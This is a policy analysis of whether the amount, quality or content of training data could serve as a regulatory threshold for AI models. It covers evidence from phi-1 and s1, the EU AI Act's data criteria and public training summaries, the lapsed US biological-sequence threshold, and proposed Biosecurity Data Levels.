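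Filtering alone clearly improved performance. A 350-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered code plateaued at 12.2% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, even after about 200 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained on the filtered code reached 17.7% after about 75 billion tokens.

The full phi-1 model had 1.3 billion parameters. After about eight passes over its 7 billion tokens, it scored 29%. The team then trained it on 180 million tokens of Python exercises, also generated by GPT-3.5, and its score rose to 50.6%. StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 33.6%. Estimated with the usual formula, phi-1's training compute was less than half a percent of StarCoder's.

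Much of phi-1's advantage, however, came from stronger models that wrote or rated its training data, and that figure excludes those models' compute. Phi-1 also specialized in short Python functions, so it's unclear how far the result applies to general-purpose models.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a still smaller dataset of 1,000 examples. The team began with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already pretrained and taught to follow instructions. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Training the model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

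The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (a competition for strong high-school mathematicians), MATH500 (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Additional training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
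| The team's chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

AIME has only 30 questions, so the increase from 26.7% to 50.0% means seven more correct answers. The model got two more right when the team kept it reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped.

A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model that much mathematics. Using all 59,000 barely improved the results, and by the team's grading only 53.6% of the solutions in the chosen set were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining on trillions of tokens had already exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning, and that the examples prompted it to use what it had learned. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same explanation, calling the ability "latent in pretrained weights". This would also help explain how reinforcement learning on a single mathematics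 problem could improve a model so much.

Larger datasets can still improve performance at this stage. A DeepSeek model of similar size, trained on 800,000 reasoning examples, scored 72.6% on AIME. But a regulator could not tell how capable a model was just from knowing that its developer had used 1,000 examples or 800,000. The same 1,000 examples would probably improve a weak base model much less. A quality rule for these later stages would therefore also have to consider the base model, even if another company had trained it.

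### Other ways to measure quality

A rule could instead be based on the share of educational or technical text in the training data. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used set of web pages, relies on a classifier that rates pages for educational value from 0 to 5. These ratings help predict scores on tests of school and university knowledge, but they favour some subjects. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, compared 26 subject areas and found that science pages scored among the highest, while a cutoff of 3 or 4 left several other areas underrepresented. A regulator worried about hacking would need to know how the classifier rates security forums and exploit code, which may not look educational. New languages also require more work. Researchers had to adapt the classifier to German for *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model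 for phones.

A developer could reduce the share of educational text in a dataset by adding junk. If 40% of the dataset is educational, adding junk equal to a fifth of its size lowers that share to 33%. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding strings of random letters, and pages with their words in random order, to ordinary web text. The additions made small models worse but harmed larger models less. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of the shuffled datasets than without them, apparently because it could still learn which words appear together. A rule could keep junk from affecting the measurement by counting the amount of educational text instead of its share.

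Diversity is harder to define. In the s1 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions by branch of mathematics and science, and the team sampled evenly across the branches. Other researchers measure how different each document is from the rest of the collection. Training on 1,000 s1 examples chosen only for diversity left the AIME score unchanged, which suggests that diversity predicts little by itself. It mattered only in combination with difficulty. A diversity figure also depends on the categories. If a developer divided mathematics into 50 branches and counted all of biology as one, a biology dataset would seem narrow however many topics it covered.

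The deduplication rate is the share of text that a developer removes because it appears elsewhere in the collection. It reflects the raw material more than the final dataset. One developer might remove 60% of a messy crawl, while another buys a clean copy of the same text and removes nothing. Measuring the duplicates left in the final dataset would avoid that problem, but a dataset that includes every document four times would look much worse than one that includes each document once. The training would be almost identical if the developer made one pass over the first dataset or four over the second. Li and colleagues also tested a method that removes pages with nearly the same meaning and found that it didn't improve their models.

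The last candidate is the loss of a reference model. A regulator would run a fixed language model over the text and record how well it predicted each token:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Low loss means that the text resembles what the reference model was trained on. In Li and colleagues' tests, choosing pages with low loss helped, but less than the fastText classifier did. A model trained on encyclopedia articles would find code or chemical notation hard to predict, even when it was excellent training material. It would find repetitive boilerplate easy. A developer could also raise the loss with odd spacing or formatting, which a large model could learn to ignore.

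### Could a regulator fix one classifier?

Heim and Koessler consider data quality crucial to capability, though they found no standard way to measure it. In their first comparison of possible metrics, they rate both training data and compute "medium" for correlation with risk. For ease of measurement, they rate compute "high" and data "medium". Their data ratings cover amount and quality together. Quality alone would presumably be rated harder to measure, since tokens are fairly easy to count.

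A regulator could standardize the measurement by publishing one classifier, setting a cutoff, and counting every token in documents that score above it. Two inspectors with the same dataset would then get the same count. The FineWeb-Edu classifier has about 110 million parameters, so scoring 15 trillion tokens with it would take roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Scoring a random sample would take far less.

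The difficulty with using quality scores is that developers could change them by rewriting the text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational quality. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose by more. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from 2 or below to passing the usual cutoff of 3.

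The experiment didn't train models on the two versions, so it can't show whether the rewriting affected what a model would learn. It also didn't test whether rewriting can lower scores, which is what a developer trying to avoid regulation would want. But if presentation can raise a score, it can probably lower one too. The DCLM classifier looks especially easy to manipulate. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists "Answer:", "Question:" and "ELI5", the forum's abbreviation, among the words that raise its score most. A developer could delete these labels from the whole dataset with a simple script and lose very little.

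A developer could also get around the rule by joining one excellent article to several poor pages and calling the result a single document, since the combined score might fall below the cutoff. The training text would be almost the same, because training programs often join documents anyway. Gunasekar and colleagues, for example, put all of phi-1's training files into one long sequence and cut it into pieces of 2,048 tokens. A regulator could remove labels and unusual formatting, then score fixed-length pieces instead of documents. It could also keep a second classifier secret, but then developers couldn't be sure in advance whether the rule covered them.

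Even if nobody tried to cheat, a fixed classifier would preserve its makers' idea of good text. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages using the same instructions as the language model that had labelled the training data, the people's scores were 0.77 points lower on average. These pages' scores had changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary text. But with a cutoff of 3 on a five-point scale, a gap that large could determine whether a large part of a dataset counts.

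A regulator could measure data quality more directly by using the DataComp-LM method. It would take a random sample of the developer's dataset, train a small standard model on it, and record the model's test scores. Training a model with 412 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 2 × 10^19 operations and cost well under $100 in chip time at 2024 prices. Changing labels or document boundaries would make little difference, because the score would depend on what the model learned. The regulator could include tests for several subjects, although such a small model would fail most of the difficult tests.

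The remaining weakness is that the same data may affect small and large models differently. Nait Saada and colleagues compared datasets by whether training on cleaner text also helped a model predict messier text, and found that the comparisons changed little between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. But their models had enough text to avoid repetition. When Mohri and colleagues trained on the same text many times, the ranking of filtered and unfiltered data reversed as the models grew. A developer could exploit this by adding shuffled text that makes the regulator's small model perform badly, then training its own much larger model long enough to overcome the damage. The extra training would count toward a compute threshold, but the quality score would understate the dataset's quality.

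## The EU AI Act's data criteria

The EU's legislators avoided these measurement problems by leaving officials to judge a model's training data. Under the EU AI Act, training data helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose and whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Act also requires providers, the companies or other bodies that put models on the EU market under their own names, to document their data and publish a summary of it. None of these rules is a data-based threshold, because none takes effect automatically at a stated amount or quality of data.

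### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, including where its developer trained it "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself, so people don't need to label it. For example, a model can learn to predict the next word of a text. The words "including where" introduce large-scale training as an example, so a model can meet the definition without it.

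Recital 98 is more definite, stating that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data "should be considered" general. Neither passage specifies how much data counts as large. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies a compute threshold they can check. The Commission will normally regard a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose compute over separate thresholds for model size and dataset size because compute combines parameters and training examples in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. It called compute "an imperfect proxy" and promised to keep looking for other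 criteria, especially ones that smaller companies could use.

According to the Commission, 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of data. The formula C = 6 × N × D shows how much data that implies:

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters would reach the same threshold with about 2.1 trillion tokens, and one with 70 billion parameters would need only 240 billion tokens. The amount of data that counts as large therefore shrinks as the model grows.

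The compute line also sorts some models differently from the recital. The Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models to justify its figure. The one with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, had the least compute, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. It falls below the line despite training on 3.3 trillion tokens. A language model with only 600 million parameters is above the line, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Those figures match Qwen3 0.6B, the phone-sized model that was a false alarm at every token threshold. A tiny model trained on a huge dataset can therefore cross a compute threshold this low, as well as a token threshold.

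The Commission set the threshold ten times lower in the draft it consulted on in spring 2025. It raised the threshold after deciding that some of its original example models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

The criterion is also only indicative, and the content of the data can help decide unclear cases. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 FLOP is probably general-purpose, and the breadth of the text is further evidence of this. A model trained with the same compute that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

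In Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, the lawyer Wouter Seinen doubted that compute was the right choice, because it was unclear how the Commission would audit the figure or what it indicated about a model's risk. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, supported compute over data on the grounds that data quality matters more than volume. The results for phi-1 and s1 support this as an objection to counting tokens, but compute doesn't measure quality either, so the argument gives little reason to prefer compute. The submission's more persuasive argument is that providers already have to track compute for other duties under the Act, such as working out energy consumption.

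### Data as a defence above 10^25 FLOP

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Because providers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main pretraining run begins. The estimate can be off by up to 30%.

Providers can estimate training compute in two ways. They can multiply parameters by tokens, as in the formula above, or multiply the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of their capacity in use. A provider that chooses the second method can notify the Commission without revealing how much data it used.

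Data becomes more important if the provider contests the classification by arguing that its model, although above the threshold, does not match the most advanced models and so poses no systemic risk. The provider has the burden of proof. The European Commission expects benchmark results or forecasts, and strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to capability, including the number of training examples and how they selected and processed the data.

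A company could reasonably argue that its model exceeds the threshold but is not among the most advanced. A model like Llama 3.1 405B, if trained today, would exceed the threshold but score far below the leading models on benchmarks. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so a model that would have qualified in 2024 might not qualify now. However, the Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a highly capable model harmless.

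If the Commission agrees with the provider, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially. A provider that had cited its small or narrow dataset would therefore probably have to report a large new round of training.

### Designation below the threshold

The Act's main data criterion concerns models that don't meet the compute threshold. Under Articles 51 and 52, the Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the quality or size of the dataset. The procedure runs as follows:

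1. The Commission opens the matter on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. The panel consists of 60 independent experts and had already met when enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.
2. The Commission assesses the model against the annex. Besides data, recital 111 of the EU AI Act mentions the number of business and end users, the model's inputs and outputs, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The test is whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.
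3. If the Commission finds that they are, it can designate the model. The extra duties apply from the moment it informs the provider.
4. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.
5. The Commission adds the model to a public list of systemic-risk models, which Article 52(6) requires it to keep up to date while protecting trade secrets.

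Because a request for reassessment must give new reasons, a provider that thinks the Commission misjudged its dataset would have to challenge the decision in the EU courts.

The Commission can also designate a model that was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if its provider failed to report it. In that case the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

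The Act assigns no weights to the Annex XIII criteria, so officials must decide how much dataset size matters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be an obvious model to consider because it falls just short of the compute threshold. Its token count would be weak evidence of capability, since the tiny Qwen3 0.6B was trained on more tokens. Its benchmark scores would be much stronger evidence. Data could be more useful for checking those scores. If a provider reported poor results for a large model trained on an unusually big and carefully filtered dataset, officials would have good reason to run their own tests.

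Designation is also likely to come late. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. A provider can calculate compute before training starts, whereas the Commission would mostly use Annex XIII later, to designate models that fell below the compute threshold.

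### Records that officials can request

Article 53 requires providers to prepare technical documentation, which can help the Commission weigh a dataset's size or quality. Annex XI specifies the contents. For training data, these include its type and origin, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. The documentation therefore gives some information on all four kinds of data criterion (amount, quality, content and origin). Providers must keep it current for as long as the model is in use and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

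A provider doesn't have to prepare this documentation if it releases the model under a free and open licence, publishes the parameters and makes no money from the model, unless the model is already in the systemic-risk class. Many models just below the compute threshold have openly available parameters. For those that meet all the conditions, the Commission may have no file on the data when it decides whether to designate the model. It would have to request the details or rely on what the developer had published.

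### The public summary and its size bands

Open-source providers do have to publish a summary of their training content. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for the main sources of data, including large public datasets, the websites that supplied the most scraped material, user data and synthetic data. It also asks providers to choose a size band for each type of data:

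| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

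The Commission made the bands wide to protect trade secrets. It designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and they have little need for an exact token count. Still, the bands are the only figures for dataset size in the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so they are the nearest thing to an official scale.

The scale is a very coarse measure of capability. The middle text band covers a ten-thousandfold range and would include both phi-1, with 7 billion tokens, and Phi-4, with 9.8 trillion. The other eleven models in the earlier comparison, from Qwen3 0.6B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would all fall in the highest band.

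The size bands are also based on a dataset's size before training begins, so extra passes over the same text don't count. Providers may leave out "dynamic datasets", which change over time, so much of the data from reinforcement learning could be excluded. They may also give the size in a unit other than tokens, and don't have to name their tokenizer.

The bands become more informative when the number of parameters is known. A model that passes once over 10 trillion tokens reaches 10^25 FLOP if it has about 167 billion active parameters:

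10^25 / (6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.67 × 10^11

If a provider reports the highest text band for a model larger than that, and trained it on the whole dataset at least once, the model's training compute must exceed the systemic-risk threshold. Officials could use this to spot a missing notification. It wouldn't work for most closed models, because their providers keep the number of parameters secret.

### What providers have published

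Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* collects the bands from several published summaries. The table combines its findings with grades from *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. The lab grades the summaries for transparency (how complete and clear the information is) and usefulness (whether people can find it and act on it).

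| Model | Provider | Text band | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | over 10 trillion | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 1 billion to 10 trillion | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | over 10 trillion | C+ | C |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | over 10 trillion | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | over 10 trillion | C | D+ |

SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and is far less capable than Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.5, but all three are in the same band. Maynard expects pressure for narrower bands to grow, since 12 trillion and 50 trillion tokens currently fall in the same one.

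SpeakLeash made Bielik, a Polish model, by further training a model from the French company Mistral. When an organisation modifies another's model in this way, the Commission wants its summary to cover only the new data. Bielik's smaller size band therefore probably leaves out all the data Mistral used, although the finished model depends on it. A strong model could appear in the lowest band for the same reason, if a developer had improved it with a small set of examples. The template asks for the name of the original model, so a reader could look up that model's summary, where one exists.

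A single summary can also cover several models if their training content is the same. The Swiss AI Initiative published one for its Apertus family, which includes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The summary is among the best so far, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, but readers can't use its size band to tell the larger models from the smaller ones.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these public summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find a similar document, without the official title, for Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data to train the model by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". They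 graded the document D for transparency and F for usefulness.

The number of summaries rose quickly as enforcement approached, but their quality improved less. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by early August and has since found 80, while another 46 models appear to need one and lack it. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had listed the specific websites it scraped, although the template asks for the most important ones. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not state which version, so outsiders couldn't tell which pages it contained. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab could not determine whether Sol needed its own, because that depends partly on how the two models are related.

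To apply a threshold based on a dataset's quality or content, a regulator would need to know the dataset's sources and their proportions. The template doesn't require providers to give the proportions, and many have described the sources only vaguely.

### The rules in late 2026

The Commission has been able to designate models under Annex XIII since 2 August 2025, but it is unclear whether it has designated any. The Brussels Times' report on the start of enforcement a year later describes the new scientific panel and tools for complaints and whistleblowers. It mentions no designations.

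The Commission can revise the compute threshold through a delegated act, a measure that lets it update parts of a law without passing a new one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief member states on a revision in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although he expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since.

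The Commission could use the same kind of act to make Annex XIII more precise, for instance by adding a number of tokens or a definition of data quality, but that seems unlikely to happen soon. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed the review of the compute threshold as a priority and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on reporting by the news service MLex. It was unclear whether the Commission could still act that year on items it had set aside.

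The two decisions affect each other. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, many more models would fall below it, and the Commission could classify the strongest of these as posing systemic risk only by showing that their capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. Officials would then rely more on Annex XIII, where the data criterion is still undefined.

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its best-known changes postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Neither change affects how the Commission classifies general-purpose models, but the 41-page regulation may include smaller amendments that do.

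Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents, access models to evaluate them and order corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the public summary correctly, but it will not investigate whether particular works were in the training data.

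In late August, the Commission sent questions about safety and security measures to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and it was reviewing their replies in October, according to the news site Arab48. The requests did not imply that any company had broken the law. The AI Office is also investigating whether providers have published the required summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab, which cites the news outlet Euractiv.

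Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they are allowed to leave gaps in the summary if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover. Ten of the twelve models in the earlier comparison came out before 2 August 2025. The Commission may never get a complete account of the training data for many models of that generation.

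## Content of data: biological sequences and pathogen data

Under Annex XIII, European officials consider the size and quality of a dataset, but the annex does not mention its subject. The United States had a rule based on subject for almost 15 months, in the biology section of Executive Order 14110. The rule lapsed in January 2025, and a group of researchers has since proposed restricting access to the most sensitive biological data itself. Both approaches assume that the subject of the training data strongly affects what a model can do. There is some direct evidence for this in biology, where developers have trained models without certain data and then tested them.

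### A lower compute line for biology

A biological sequence is the order of the units in a molecule of DNA, RNA or protein, written as a string of letters. Developers can train a model on these strings much as they would on text. By learning to predict missing letters, the model picks up patterns that can help researchers work out a protein's shape or design a new protein.

The executive order's reporting thresholds, 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models developers had to report. A developer could have trained a model entirely on virus genomes without reporting it if training took fewer than 10^23 operations. Llama 3.1 405B was below the general threshold, while a protein model trained with a three-hundredth of its compute was above the biological one.

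In early 2024 even the lower line was above almost everything in the field. Epoch AI, in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024), reviewed nearly a hundred models and named one that exceeded it. This was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters and about 1 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives its compute:

6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^23 operations

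That is six times the threshold. But Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese company, had finished training the model four months before President Biden signed the order. The Commerce Department was collecting reports from American companies, so the clause may not have covered any known model when it took effect.

More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the reporting threshold. Epoch AI estimated that compute for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year, which suggested that several developers would soon have to report. Epoch AI later had data on more than 360 models, and *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a marked slowdown afterwards.

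### How much data is "primarily"?

The order did not define "primarily". The natural reading is more than half, but the share depends on whether the data is counted in characters or tokens. Some models read DNA one letter per token, whereas a token of English text in Llama 3 averages almost four characters. If a developer combined 1 trillion letters of DNA with 3 trillion characters of English, the DNA would make up a quarter of the characters but about 57% of the tokens, so the data would be primarily biological only if counted in tokens.

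A large general model could also be trained on a great deal of biological data, even if that data made up far less than half of the total. Epoch AI's example is Galactica-120B, a language model for science trained with more than 10^23 operations. Its training data included major protein and gene databases but was mostly text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply. Larger models fall further below half. A model trained with 10^25 operations is typically trained on around 10 trillion tokens, while the main public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences. At 300 tokens per sequence, these would make up about 2 trillion tokens, or a fifth of the total. Epoch AI warned that such a model might match or outperform smaller, purely biological models that did have to be reported.

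Because the clause depended on the share of biological data, developers could easily avoid it. Adding slightly more than 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text to xTrimoPGLM-100B's training data would have brought the share of protein data below half. Training compute would have doubled to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, still far below the general threshold. A rule based on the amount of biological data would have prevented this.

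The order also did not explain how to treat a model built on another one. If a developer takes a language model and trains it further on protein data, the new data is entirely biological, but the data behind the finished model is still mostly text. Building on existing models is common. In a later survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 253 of 1,196 models started from an existing one.

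The term "biological sequence data" was also very broad. In UniProtKB, a widely used protein database, 97% of entries come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria. Only 2% come from viruses, and only some of those viruses are known to cause disease. A developer studying crop proteins therefore faced the same threshold as one studying influenza. Yet the clause didn't mention laboratory measurements of what a virus does, which may aid misuse more than the sequence alone.

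### Does compute suit biology?

Even with a better definition, compute may be the wrong thing to measure. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds made sense in biology. Such a threshold only works if more compute reliably brings more capability, and researchers had published little evidence of this for specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict a protein's shape. Data quality seemed to matter much more for these tools than for general-purpose models. They also need only about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold could make more sense for large language-style models of biology, though there was little evidence on scaling for those models either.

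Epoch AI's later survey similarly concludes that data availability and quality limit progress in biological AI more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse. The largest training runs for purely biological models use about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of what leading general models use, and most biological models are far smaller.

A threshold of 10^23 operations also does little to exempt small developers. That much computation would cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Epoch AI's survey gives a much higher figure, in the high millions of dollars for 10^24 operations, which implies several hundred thousand for 10^23. A well-funded university group could afford either amount, and universities produce most of the published models in this field.

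Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, proposed a different combination of data and compute. They wanted oversight of models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations. A lower compute threshold would apply only to models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. A large model of crop proteins would therefore be subject only to the higher threshold. Someone would have to decide which data is especially sensitive, a decision the order had avoided by covering all biological sequences.

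### What followed the order

The biological threshold began to drop out of American policy before the executive order was revoked. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed permanent quarterly reporting in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposed rule's only threshold for models was 10^26 operations, and the department planned to deal with biological models in "a separate survey". It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models or computing clusters, and described all of them as well-resourced technology firms, which suggests that it did not have university biology groups in mind.

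The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump revoked the order two months later.

No later federal rule appears to have kept a threshold that combines biological data with compute. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, describes current policy and several bills but mentions no such threshold. It is a short overview, so it may omit a less prominent bill that contains one. Congress has not passed any law giving the government broad authority over AI development.

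Recent policies focus on laboratory work and the supply of physical material. A July 2026 White House policy on high-risk life sciences research covers the creation of dangerous biological agents designed on a computer, but it doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including model development, unless an entity of concern such as a hostile country is involved. A second policy, from November 2026, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check their customers and the sequences they order. These requirements don't necessarily apply to people who train models.

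Several bills would increase the supply of biological training data. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Congress takes steps to make biological data a strategic national resource* describes a bill to sequence the genomes of plants, animals, fungi and microbes on public land, and another to set up a national network of automated laboratories to generate data. A third would develop standards to make biological datasets ready for AI. Legislators could pursue all of these aims and still restrict a small amount of pathogen data, but the bills show that their attention has gone to expanding the supply.

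### Models trained without virus data

The case for a content rule depends on whether particular data gives a model particular abilities. Two developers have tested this by leaving out virus data, partly as a safety measure. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 performed noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins from training. Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute with 40 billion parameters. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the model performed poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans.

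Bloomfield and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not their size, so a regulator could not use them to set a limit on virus data. The tests also cover only prediction on a computer. A model's design may not work, and someone would still have to make and test it in a laboratory. But the results support the idea that the content of training data matters, since Evo 2 is among the largest biological models and still did badly on a subject missing from its training data.

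There is similar evidence for language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter first used a list of terms to find suspect documents, then a classifier to judge them. The models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject, with no noticeable loss of performance on unrelated subjects. They could still use the missing information if someone included it in a prompt.

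These models differed in what they had learned, but a compute threshold would have treated them alike because they were the same size. A content criterion could have separated them, so in this respect the evidence for content is better than the evidence for counting tokens.

Later training can restore some of the capability that a developer removed by filtering the training data. A threshold based only on the original data would therefore exempt a model that another developer could make risky with further training. A content rule would have to apply again whenever someone trained the model on new data, however little compute they used. It would also have to make the later developer responsible for reporting, since the original developer might not know about the new training.

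Few developers of biological models exclude hazardous data voluntarily. In Epoch AI's survey, only 1.4% of the models other than leading language models had any documented safeguards, and about a third of those filtered their training data. Jassi Pannu, who works on biosecurity at Johns Hopkins University, told Axios that developers who filter have to make their best guess because there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*).

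### Biosecurity Data Levels

Pannu and her co-authors have tried to supply that guidance. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., *Science*, 2026) calls for restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data. A companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in more detail. The table describes each level in general terms.

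| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Download limits, access logs, alerts for unusual use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, persist or escape detection | Accredited users | Physical security keys, hidden marks to trace leaks |
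| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use | Secure research environment, decoy records, real-time risk scoring |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance | Secure research environment, full record of the data's history, facial recognition |

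The names resemble those of the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated, so a BDL-3 dataset need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory. A dataset's level depends on the ability it could give a model and how much that ability could contribute to a pandemic. The general definitions do not include the dataset's size, although the paper says more detailed rules will probably specify quantities.

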